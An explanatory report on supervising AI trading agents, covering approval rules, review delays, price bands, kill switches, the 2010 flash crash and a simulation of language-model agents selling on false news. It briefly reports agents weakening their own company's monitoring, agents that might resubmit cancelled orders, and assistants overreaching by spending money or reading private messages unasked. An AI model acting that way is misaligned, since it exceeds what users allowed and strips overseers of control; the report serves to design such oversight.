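*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes large US banks giving agents roles in trading, treasury and wealth management. In the Risk.net report *AI could shrink trader roles*, one senior figure wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. One risk manager could hardly approve every order from eight busy agents, so such a desk would have to rely on thresholds and mandates.

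### An experiment with rules that users write

How well a standing mandate works depends on the rules in it. In August 2026, Yan tested how well ordinary people write such rules, with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each of them supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included handling email and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

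One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Whenever an action fell under an "ask" rule, the software stopped and asked them.

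| | Approved every action | Decided what a model flagged | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the software asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests during the day | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided case by case (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the flagged actions, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

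Yan randomly assigned only the initial participants to groups, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone. In the initial sample of 94, the rule writers blocked 25.0 points less than people who decided case by case, with an interval from 9.8 to 40.2. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the later recruits probably didn't create it.

The main problem was that most rules left the decision until later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 during the day, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

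It isn't clear why the rule writers approved so much when the software asked. This may be partly because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received fewer requests. That can't be the only reason, because the group also let through more overreach in total. Perhaps writing rules made people feel already protected. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 but saved only 13 seconds in total, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving would probably grow over months of use, since people write the rules only once.

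A standing mandate adds protection only where it settles a decision in advance. If most of its rules are "ask", it is case-by-case approval with fewer requests, and people in this experiment handled those requests worse, so "ask" isn't a cautious middle option.

Trading mandates may do somewhat better than these rules. The participants had to choose one answer for all spending, and few people want that answer to be "never". A trading customer can write "never more than $500 per order", which blocks large mistakes without blocking everything else. But the participants had no real money at stake, and nobody has run the same test with trades.

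### Whether experts would set better limits

The experiment didn't include rules written by experts, but its results allow a rough estimate of their effect on actions that involved private information. Both such actions in the task were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 rule writers chose "never", and the group let through 36 of 70 such actions. If an expert had set "never" for everyone, the share of all overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%. That is still below the 60% blocked by people who reviewed each action, and the estimate assumes the expert knew in advance what would happen that day.

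In the other categories, a "never" rule would also have blocked necessary actions, such as paying for the ride to the airport. An expert would need narrower rules based on the amount or the recipient.

Brokers have some advantages in writing these rules, because they can see the mistakes agents make across thousands of accounts, while each customer has seen only a few. But a broker knows less about each customer's plans, and it may earn more when customers trade more. A sensible compromise would be for the broker to set a low default cap that the customer could lower at once but raise only after a delay. Coinbase currently applies no cap until the customer sets one.

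Raising a limit should also take a step that the agent can't complete. Circle asks for a one-time code, sent by email, before it changes an agent's spending policy. This protects the customer only if the agent can't read their email.

Yan suggests that software could help customers write narrower rules over time. If a customer keeps approving payments to the same supplier, the software could offer to allow those payments automatically and continue to ask about new suppliers. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the customer can cancel before the agent acts. A customer who is asleep would miss the countdown and learn of the action only afterwards.

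## Setting the length of review in portfolio and spot trading

A countdown, like any other review before a trade, makes the agent wait. Waiting usually does less harm to a portfolio trade than to a spot trade on a short-lived signal, and simple arithmetic shows how long the review can be for each.

### The two costs of waiting

Waiting has an average cost and a random one. The average cost is the profit a customer can expect to lose by trading later. If a trading signal fades at a steady rate, its half-life determines how much is left:

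value after a delay of t = starting value × 2^(−t/half-life)

Half the value remains after one half-life and a quarter after two. Real signals don't always fade this smoothly, so the formula is an approximation.

The random cost comes from price movements during the wait, which can help the customer as easily as hurt them. If each price change is independent of the last, the typical movement (one standard deviation) grows with the square root of the wait, so a four-day wait exposes the customer to twice the typical movement of a one-day wait.

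In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) use the same assumption to work out how quickly to carry out a large trade. Trading fast moves the price against the trader, while trading slowly leaves more time for the price to change. They score each trading schedule by its expected cost plus λ times the variance of that cost, where λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk.

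### A spot trade on a ten-minute signal

Suppose an agent reads a headline and wants to buy $10,000 of a cryptocurrency. The signal predicts a gain of 40 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or $40. The signal's half-life is ten minutes, and trading costs 10 basis points. For comparison, Swedroe's *Trading Cost Truths* reports that the average trade moves the price of a large company's shares by almost 9 basis points and a small company's by almost 19.

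| Wait | Value of the signal | Profit after trading costs | Typical price move while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 basis points | $30 | None |
| 5 minutes | 28 | $18 | $24 either way |
| 10 minutes | 20 | $10 | $33 either way |
| 15 minutes | 14 | $4 | $41 either way |
| 20 minutes | 10 | $0 | $47 either way |
| 30 minutes | 5 | A loss of $5 | $58 either way |

The last column assumes that the price typically moves 4% in a day. A 15-minute review costs about $26 of the expected $40. After 20 minutes, the customer would do better to refuse the trade even if the agent's reasoning was perfect.

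### A portfolio 5% off target

Suppose a $200,000 portfolio should hold 60% in shares but has slipped to 55%, and the agent proposes moving $10,000 from bonds to shares. If shares earn 4% a year more than bonds on average, that $10,000 would earn an extra $400 a year. With 252 trading days in a year, delaying the trade by one day would cost about $1.60.

The random part is much bigger. At a volatility of 20% a year, prices typically move about 1.26% in a day, or $126 either way on $10,000. A one-day delay would lose money on about 50.5% of days and make money on the rest. If a customer approves a purchase a day late and it costs $200 more, the increase is almost entirely due to luck, though the customer may blame the review.

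Some customers will still dislike the extra uncertainty. Almgren and Chriss illustrate their method with a risk aversion (λ) of one millionth per dollar, which would add less than two cents to the cost of the one-day delay. Their example is a large institutional sale, and a household is probably more cautious, but even a λ fifty times higher would add only about 80 cents.

If the portfolio instead holds too many shares, the customer earns slightly more on average during the delay, but at a higher risk than they chose.

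### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth having if it saves more than it costs:

error probability × loss avoided × catch rate > cost of delay + cost of the reviewer's time

A firm can measure the reviewer's catch rate by including false orders among those under review. If an error in either $10,000 trade would lose $1,000 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, each percentage point of error probability adds $6 to the value of the review. The table shows how likely an error has to be for the review to be worth its cost.

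| Review | Cost of delay | Break-even error probability | Break-even with $2 of reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot trade, 2 minutes | $5.20 | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Spot trade, 15 minutes | $26 | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Portfolio trade, 1 day | $1.60 | 0.27% | 0.6% |
| Portfolio trade, 5 days | $8 | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Two minutes of review by someone paid $60 an hour costs $2. In the one-day portfolio case, that is more than the cost of delaying the trade for the whole day, so the firm should worry more about wasting the reviewer's time than about trading late.

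The rule compares a reviewed trade with an unreviewed one, but the customer can also forbid this kind of trade altogether. A correct spot trade earns $30 if the agent makes it at once, and an error loses $1,000, so unreviewed trades lose money on average if more than about 3% of them are errors. After a 15-minute review, a correct trade earns only $4 and 40% of the errors still get through, so reviewed trades lose money on average if more than 1% of the proposed trades are errors. The 15-minute review is therefore never the best choice, because the customer does better to skip the review when the error probability is below about 3% and to forbid the trades when it is higher.

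A two-minute review, by contrast, is the best of the three choices when the error probability is between roughly 0.9% and 6%. In this example, a review that takes longer than about eight and a half minutes is not the best choice at any error probability.

A shorter review may also catch fewer mistakes. Suppose 2% of trades are errors, and the reviewer catches 40% of them in two minutes or 60% in fifteen. On the spot trade, the quick review saves $8 and costs $5.20, while the long one saves $12 and costs $26. For the portfolio, a full-day review that catches 60% of errors is clearly better than a rushed one that catches 40%, because it saves $4 more and costs only $1.60 more. People in the approval-screen experiment described earlier took about half a minute per decision, so much of a 15-minute review may be spent waiting for someone to open the request. A firm can shorten that wait without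 rushing the review by keeping a reviewer on duty.

The error probability is the hardest number to find. If a firm has thoroughly checked n trades and found no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. It would need about 70 clean trades to show that the rate is under 4.3%, and about 1,100 to show that it is under 0.27%. An agent that makes ten portfolio trades a year would take more than a century to reach 1,100. Its owner can't show from experience that reviews are unnecessary, and since reviews cost so little, the sensible default is to keep them.

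### How often a portfolio needs rebalancing

Studies of rebalancing mostly cover how often to trade, not how long to wait once a trade is due. They are still useful for setting the length of review, because if a month's difference in schedule hardly affects the result, a day's delay for review can't matter much either.

*Rational rebalancing* (Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2022), a study from the fund manager Vanguard, compared fixed schedules for rebalancing a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, using a range of simulated future returns and trading costs. Rebalancing once a year came out best and daily rebalancing worst. An investor would have been willing to pay a fee of 0.51% a year, or about $1,020 on a $200,000 portfolio, to have the annual schedule instead of the daily one. The study left out taxes, which would probably favour trading even less often. Never rebalancing was also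 a poor choice, because a 60/40 portfolio left alone from the end of 1989 would have held 80% in shares by the end of 2021.

Two other studies also found that very frequent trading lowers returns. *Functionally Generated Portfolios Under Stochastic Transaction Costs* (2025) modelled a strategy that regularly resets its weights, over 1,000 days that included a temporary jump in trading costs. The strategy finished about 2.3% behind the market when it rebalanced daily, 0.9% ahead when it rebalanced every five days, and 1.8% ahead at ten days, with almost the same result at twenty. *Macroscopic properties of equity markets* (2024) found that, if each trade cost 0.25%, an equally weighted portfolio rebalanced every day or two did worse in most years than one left alone. In most years, rebalancing frequency mattered less than how the portfolio was weighted, though timing made a noticeable difference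 around the crises of 2000 and 2008.

A portfolio can also be rebalanced when it drifts too far from its target, rather than on a fixed date. In *The rebalancing edge*, Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that checks the portfolio daily but trades only when the share of stocks is two percentage points off target. Each trade is small because it brings the share back only to 1.75 points off target. They estimated the rule's benefit at 0.21% a year compared with monthly rebalancing and 0.05% compared with quarterly. Vanguard uses this rule in its own retirement funds, so it has an interest in the result.

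The rule triggered 92 trades in ten simulated years, or about nine a year, which is few enough for a person to approve each one. With shares moving 1.26% on a typical day, waiting a day would shift a 60/40 split by about 0.3 points, which is small compared with the two-point trigger.

The choice of day can matter more than the delay. Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* that when large funds hold too many shares and sell them to rebalance, share returns fall by 17 basis points over the next day. That is $17 on a $10,000 trade, or about ten times the average cost of a day's delay. Other traders can predict these sales because many funds rebalance at the end of a month or quarter. Harvey, writing for the CFA Institute, estimates the cost to investors at up to 8 basis points a year. A household's trades are too small to attract attention,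 but its agent may do better by avoiding the dates when the large funds trade.

### How fast trading signals fade

*Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) reports the half-lives of three signals in 15 commodity futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods such as copper or coffee at a later date. The three signals were based on price changes over the past five days, one year and five years, respectively. The values in the last two columns are calculated from these half-lives using the decay formula.

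| Signal based on | Half-life | Value lost in a one-day review | Value lost in a five-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past five days | 2.4 days | 25% | 76% |
| The past year | 206 days | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| The past five years | 700 days | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The same one-day review is expensive for the first signal and trivial for the other two, although all three apply to the same contracts.

Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen conclude that when trading is costly, an investor combining such signals should move only part of the way towards the ideal portfolio each day and give less weight to fast-fading signals. The investor divides each signal by 1 + kφ, where φ is the fraction of the signal that fades in a day and k rises with trading costs. If k were 10, the five-day signal would lose about 72% of its weight and the one-year signal about 3%. After costs, the strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return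 above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) was about 20% higher than that of the best method that optimized only one period ahead.

Their model doesn't include a reviewer, but a compulsory review also makes it harder to act quickly. An agent that has to wait for approval should probably rely more on slow signals for the same reason. Otherwise it will keep proposing trades that are no longer worth making by the time approval arrives.

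*Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) has more recent figures, for a stock-picking strategy that combined traditional signals with AI-generated ones. With the shortest delay a trader could achieve in practice, its Sharpe ratio was 1.65. One more day, enough for an overnight review, reduced it modestly to 1.56. A second extra day reduced it to 1.15, and a total delay of ten days reduced it to 0.83. The decline was uneven, and the strategy seems to contain some information that loses its value within a week and some that stays useful much longer.

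*The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) shows that a signal that fades faster is also more expensive to trade on, because the trader has to buy faster and their own orders push up the price more. A reviewer who uses up part of the signal's half-life leaves the agent with less time to trade, so a large order will either move the price more or miss more of the profit.

A firm can measure the half-life of its agent's signals by recording the price when each signal appears and calculating what the trade would have earned after delays of, for example, 1, 5, 15 and 30 minutes. This requires many trades. If individual trade results typically vary by 1%, an average over 100 trades has a standard error of 10 basis points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a remaining value of 14 basis points from one of 5 basis points. With 2,500 trades, the standard error falls to 2 basis points.

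### What slow execution has cost investors

*The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) defines implementation shortfall as the difference in return between a real portfolio and a paper portfolio, an imaginary one in which each trade happens at the price when the investor decided to make it. The shortfall includes fees, the spread, the effect of the investor's own orders on the price, and the profit lost while an order waits.

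*Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (Leinweber, 2002) gives the best-known example. Value Line published a newsletter recommending stocks and ran a fund that made the same trades. The fund waited briefly after publication to avoid trading ahead of subscribers. From 1979 to 1991, the newsletter's paper portfolio gained 26.2% a year and the real fund gained 16.1%. Over twelve years at those rates, $10,000 would grow to about $163,000 on paper and $60,000 in the fund.

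Delay explains only part of that gap, and the two returns don't show how much. Later measurements don't isolate the effect of delay either. Patton and Weller (2018) estimated that mutual funds lose 7.2% to 7.6% a year when they implement momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers. About half of that loss came from the funds' inability to sell short. These figures are good evidence that a paper profit can vanish in practice, but they don't show what an extra hour of review would cost.

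Moallemi and Sağlam (2013), in *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading*, isolate the delay itself. They model a trader who wants to sell one share within ten seconds and keeps adjusting the asking price as the market moves. A delay means that each adjustment relies on an old price. Their approximation for the loss, as a fraction of the spread, is

(σ√t / s) × √(ln(s² / (2πσ²t)))

where t is the delay, σ is the stock's volatility and s is the spread. For Goldman Sachs shares on one day in January 2010, a half-second delay, about as fast as a person can react, cost about 20% of the spread. That was roughly one cent on a $170 share, or 70 cents on a $10,000 trade.

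That is a serious cost to a firm that trades all day, but most retail customers could ignore it. The formula also can't be applied to a human review, because with these figures it has no solution for delays longer than about three seconds. Over 15 minutes, the Goldman price would typically move more than six times the spread, so the trader would gain little by choosing the asking price carefully.

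Some investors gain by trading slowly. Leinweber analysed 13,651 share purchases, worth almost $2 billion, that a large US pension fund made in 1991, and found that patient trading reduced costs. Some of the orders took 21 trading days to fill. *Portfolio Execution* states that trading costs affect long-term value investors less than they affect short-term investors who trade on information, which is much the same distinction as in the two worked examples.

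### When a portfolio trade is urgent and a spot trade can wait

The type of trading is only a rough guide to the length of review. Someone who buys $5,000 of ether to hold for five years is making a spot trade, but if they expect it to earn 4% a year more than cash, a day's delay costs them about 55 cents on average, so they have time to review the decision overnight.

By contrast, a review lasting several days would lose some of the gains that a portfolio following short-lived signals is meant to capture. *Portfolio Optimization under Dynamic Rebalancing via Topological Data Analysis and News Sentiments* (2026) tested portfolios chosen partly from the tone of news coverage. Rebalancing every three days generally earned more than rebalancing every ten, even relative to the risk, though it cost more and produced larger swings.

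Debt can make an ordinary portfolio trade urgent. Suppose a customer holds $200,000 of shares, half bought with borrowed money, and the broker requires the customer's own stake to stay above 30% of the holding. If the shares fall by 30%, the holding is worth $140,000 and the stake is $40,000, or 28.6%. The broker issues a margin call, a demand to restore the stake. The customer could meet it by selling about $6,700 of shares and using the money to repay debt.

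If the shares fall another 5% while the agent's proposed sale waits for approval, the customer will have to sell $23,000 instead. The required sale more than triples because the loss comes entirely out of the customer's stake. If the customer still hasn't answered, the broker can choose what to sell. A customer who borrows should therefore decide in advance which holdings the agent may sell to meet a margin call, and let it sell them without asking.

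Market turmoil makes waiting riskier even for customers with no debt. If annual volatility rises from 20% to 80%, the typical one-day move on the $10,000 trade grows from $126 to about $500. In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues calculated that a 60/40 portfolio rebalanced monthly would have been 7 percentage points off target on 23 March 2020, and one rebalanced quarterly would have been 10 points off. In a $200,000 portfolio, that is $14,000 to $20,000 in the wrong asset.

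But trading quickly at such times is also expensive. Zhang and colleagues found in 2022 that trading costs can rise tenfold in a turbulent market. On a trade that normally costs $10, waiting a few days for costs to return to normal could save $90, but the price could move by several times that amount in either direction. A customer could reasonably choose either course, so a person should decide, preferably before the turmoil starts.

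### Approving a whole plan

A reviewer can increase risk by approving linked trades one at a time. Suppose an agent expects one oil company to do better than another, and proposes buying $50,000 of the first and selling $50,000 of the second short. If each stock has an annual volatility of 20% and their correlation is 0.9, the pair typically gains or loses about $280 in a day. If the reviewer approves the purchase, which looks safer, and leaves the short sale until the next day, the purchase alone typically gains or loses about $630 in a day, more than twice as much as the pair.

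Rebalancing trades have a milder version of this problem. If the reviewer approves the sale of bonds but not the purchase of shares, $10,000 sits in cash. If the reviewer approves the purchase first, the account may not have the money, or the broker may lend it.

Approving the trades as one plan avoids both problems, because the software can send the orders together. The plan should also cover a partial failure. For instance, if the short sale doesn't fill within a minute of the purchase, the software could sell the shares it bought. That costs some money, but it doesn't leave the customer holding only one of the two positions overnight.

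Almgren and Chriss's theory suggests that a reviewer can often approve the whole schedule for a large order before trading starts. Under their assumptions, past price changes don't help predict future ones, so a trader halfway through has no reason to depart from the original schedule. They also found that exploiting short-run price patterns adds little, especially for large portfolios.

News is the exception. If a company will publish its results on Wednesday afternoon, the best approach in their model is to follow one schedule until then and choose another once the results are known. The reviewer could return then, or approve a separate schedule for each likely outcome beforehand. The schedule can't account for unexpected news, so they recommend watching the market and reacting quickly.

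### Price bands and expiry times

Approval takes time, so the price may have changed by the time the reviewer decides. A price band and an expiry time on the approval guard against this, and the right values for both depend on the trade.

For the spot trade, the signal determines the upper end of the band. If the asset costs $100, the agent expects it to reach $100.40, and trading costs 10 cents, the customer gains nothing by paying more than $100.30. The band also needs a lower end, because a large fall may mean that bad news came out after the reviewer approved the trade. If the price typically moves 4% in a day, it will rarely fall by more than 1% in 20 minutes. A band from $99.00 to $100.30 would therefore let the trade proceed after ordinary movements and send it back for a new decision after an unusual one.

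Approval requests should expire when the signal no longer covers the cost of trading, which is after 20 minutes in this example. Suppose the reviewer answers half of the requests in 5 minutes and half in 25. If the agent makes every approved trade, including the late ones that lose money, it earns an average of $7.70 per request after costs. If late approvals expire, the average rises to $9.10.

Expiry matters even more for an approved order that is already waiting in the market at a fixed price. Moallemi and Sağlam compare such an order to an option, because other traders can choose whether to accept it. If an agent offers to buy at $50 and bad news makes the shares worth $48, a faster trader will sell to it at $50. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of research on British shares, reports that races to trade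 on out-of-date prices last 79 millionths of a second on average. The customer can shorten the exposure by having the software hold the approved order and send it only when the price is inside the band.

Portfolio approvals can last longer and have wider bands. A band of 2.5% either side would cover about 95% of one-day moves at 20% volatility. Approving a target often makes more sense than approving a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the portfolio held $110,000 in shares and $90,000 in bonds, so reaching 60% shares required moving $10,000 into shares. If shares rise by 5% before the approval arrives, the required amount becomes $7,800. If they fall by 5%, it becomes $12,200. The customer could approve "bring shares to 60%, buying no more than $12,500", and the software would calculate the amount when it trades.

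### Reviewing the strategy instead of each trade

When a signal fades within minutes, a person can review the strategy in advance and let the agent make individual trades within limits. Vanguard's threshold rule works this way for slow trading. People debated the two-point trigger and tested it in simulations, and software can now apply it every day without further debate.

Reviewing the strategy costs much less than reviewing each trade. Suppose the spot agent makes 200 trades a month. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would cost about $5,200 a month in lost profit. Spending four hours a month reviewing the strategy would cost $240 at $60 an hour, or $1.20 per trade. Even if the strategy review prevented only 10% of the errors, it would pay for itself once the error probability passed 1.2%, compared with 4.3% for reviewing each trade.

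The two kinds of review catch different mistakes. A strategy review can find that the agent buys too late, relies on a poor news source or loses money whenever the market is quiet. It won't stop a single order with an extra zero, which requires hard limits. The customer can also have someone review each trade just after the agent makes it. In a liquid asset, reversing a mistaken $10,000 purchase might cost $20, plus or minus the price move since then. Reviewing trades afterward works when an error loses money gradually, as with an unsuitable holding, but not when the agent has already overpaid.

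The reviewer should test the strategy with the delays it will face in practice. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.18 if the agent trades on the same day as the signal, which the paper notes is impossible, and 1.65 with a realistic delay. A reviewer who saw only the first figure would overestimate the strategy's Sharpe ratio by about a third.

Once the agent is trading, the reviewer can keep a paper portfolio of the same trades, priced at the moment the agent decided on each one. If the gap between the paper and actual results grows from 10 basis points a trade to 25, the signal may be fading faster or the orders may have become too large for the market. If the expected profit on paper is 40 basis points a trade, a gap of 25 still leaves 15, but a gap of 40 means the strategy has stopped making money, even though each trade may look reasonable.

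Approval of a strategy also needs an expiry date, and it should lapse early if the firm changes the language model, the data sources or the instructions.

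## Building stops that act before a person can

If a person reviews an agent's strategy rather than each trade, nobody may be watching when something goes wrong. Software then has to stop the agent, and a person takes over afterwards.

### Four kinds of stop

| Stop | What sets it off | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | An order that would break a cap | Refuses that order | The customer or firm sets the cap, and the broker may add its own |
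| Automatic halt | A measured trigger, such as a sharp price fall | Blocks new orders, usually for a set time | The firm or the broker |
| Kill switch | Usually a person | Blocks new orders and cancels open ones | The customer, the firm's duty staff or the broker |
| Exchange pause | A price stuck at the edge of its permitted range | Stops everyone from trading that share for a few minutes | The exchange |

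A hard limit checks one order at a time. Suppose an account may hold at most 300 shares. It already holds 100, and an order for another 150 is waiting in the market. If the agent tries to buy 100 more, the software adds the three numbers, gets 350 and refuses the order. Software that ignored the waiting order would count only 200 and let the new one through.

An automatic halt stops trading without waiting for a person or a language model. A small program checks prices and account losses against set limits, perhaps once a second. When they cross a limit, the program blocks the agent's new orders, cancels the waiting ones if the firm has chosen that, and alerts a person. The program should get its figures directly from the broker or the exchange, because the agent may have misread them.

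A kill switch should block new orders before it cancels existing ones. Otherwise the agent may detect the cancellations and resubmit the orders.

Other industries have long used automatic stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Unlike a refinery, an AI agent may interfere with its own controls. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. A stop must therefore lie outside everything the agent has permission to change.

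### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 600 points in five minutes. That brought the day's fall to almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Twenty minutes later, the index had regained most of those 600 points.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of these contracts and soon traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

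In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they added only about 200 to their holdings. A second later, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling eased and buyers returned in that time, which was too short for anyone to investigate. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. Buyers might have returned without the pause, so one crash can't prove that the pause ended the fall.

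Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, leaving few orders in the market. Some shares in well-known companies traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The halts protected the firms that used them but also removed buyers when they were most needed.

In 2010, US exchanges had rules for halting the whole market, but these required a 10% fall in the Dow and didn't trigger. Under the current rules, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. Another rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

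These pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, and the prices of many exchange-traded funds stopped matching the value of the shares they held. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading.

### How three language models reacted to bad news

Agents could cause a similar crash without a software fault if enough of them decided to sell at once. Wang and Saxena tested this by asking three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to manage a holding of 300 shares. None of the three was among the strongest models available by late 2026. Each made 324 decisions across a range of recent price changes. In half the cases, the model also saw an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

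DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. The two models tested with other kinds of bad news, such as a chief executive's resignation, reacted in much the same way.

The models differed more when there was no news. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if the shares were losing money.

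Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything on a fake press release from 2000. Luna mostly held its shares after a false 2013 news tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion, usually answering that the news needed confirmation. Gemini mostly did not sell on the original wording of the 2013 tweet, and many of its answers called the tweet a hoax. When Wang and Saxena removed a name that identified the event, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. A model's ability to recognise a famous hoax is therefore poor evidence that it would detect a new one.

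### What 400 agents did to a simulated market

The simulation covers an hour of trading in one stock, worth $100 a share. Ordinary investors buy when the price falls below $100, and buy faster the further it falls. Each agent holds 300 shares for one customer and makes a decision every four minutes, about as fast as TradingAgents in the earlier timing test. It buys or sells as often as the real model did in a similar situation. Wang and Saxena ran the market with up to 800 agents and repeated each setting 50 times.

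The tests covered a false report, a large sale by another investor, and an outside crash like the one in 2010. The table gives the average of the deepest price falls. Where it shows a range, the result depended on which language model the agents used.

| Setting | False report | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.5% to 9.6% | 2.6% to 6.7% | 9.2% to 17.3% |
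| With an automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With hard limits | 3.6% | 2.6% to 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With a second source required for news | 0.1% | 2.6% to 6.7% | 9.2% to 17.3% |
| With the halt and the limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In the large sale, an investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and the price fell by 2.6%. The 400 agents also held 120,000 shares between them, but a false report made the price fall more than three times as far. The agents sold within about four minutes, each selling its whole holding in one order. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false report pushed the price down by at least 5% in 2% of runs, compared with 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 300.

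The automatic halt blocked new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within one minute. The trigger was a fall of roughly 0.2%, judging by the simulation's normal price movements. The hard limits capped each account at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding. These limits were less effective against the false report because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

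Requiring a second source was fully effective against the false report but had no effect when agents reacted to prices. Its effectiveness also depends on the second source being independent. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still crashed.

### What a person could do in four minutes

In one run that Wang and Saxena describe, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the false report, then fell to about $91. During those four minutes, the agents were still working out what to do, so a person had time to act before any harm occurred.

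A customer who saw the report, doubted it and paused the agent could avoid a loss. Customers in this simulation lost 5.2% on average, or about $1,560 on a $30,000 holding. But the agent had sent no order yet, so the customer would need to be following the news or watching a screen that showed the agent's plan.

Individual customers could hardly have prevented the crash. If half of them had paused their agents, the other 200 customers' agents would still have crashed the market in about nine runs out of ten. About three-quarters would have had to pause their agents within minutes to make a crash unlikely.

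A broker with all 400 accounts could stop every agent at once. The staff in the invented drill described earlier took 10 minutes 45 seconds to stop one agent, which would be too late here. If they had agreed on warning signs beforehand, they could skip understanding and deciding, and stop the agents in 4 minutes 15 seconds. The agents' orders would arrive between about four and eight minutes after the report, so the staff would block more than 90% of them.

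That works only if the alert comes with the report. If it comes with the first sale, the same response ends 8 minutes 15 seconds after the report, and the agents have already sold by then. The broker needs software that monitors the news or the agents' draft plans, or an automatic halt that doesn't need those four minutes.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

Wang and Saxena added a version of Limit Up-Limit Down to the simulated market. It didn't pause trading in any of 300 runs with a false report, because the permitted band moved down with the price.

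Suppose a share trades at $100 for one minute and then falls steadily to $92 over the next four. Its five-minute average is now $96.80, and the bottom of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price is still inside the band, so trading has not paused even though the share has lost 8%.

The outside crash was faster, and the exchange paused trading about twice per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pauses reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still deeper than the 9.2% fall without agents. An exchange pause gives some protection against sudden moves, but a firm shouldn't count on it to catch its agent's mistakes.

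### When a limit should stop trading instead of selling

A stop-loss order sells an asset once its price falls to a chosen level. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, stop-losses were far more dangerous than limits that only halted the agent, even though those limits left the customer holding a falling share. With stop-losses set at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

Each sale lowered the price for everyone else, which set off more stop-loss sales. The automatic halt couldn't stop this because the stop-loss orders didn't pass through it. With the halt switched on, all 150 outside crashes still ended in a collapse.

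The simulated agents probably did worse than real customers would, because they had similar holdings and the same 3% trigger. Real customers buy at different prices and choose different triggers, so their sales would be more spread out. One customer's stop-loss in a heavily traded share has little effect on the price. The danger grows if a broker gives thousands of agents the same default trigger.

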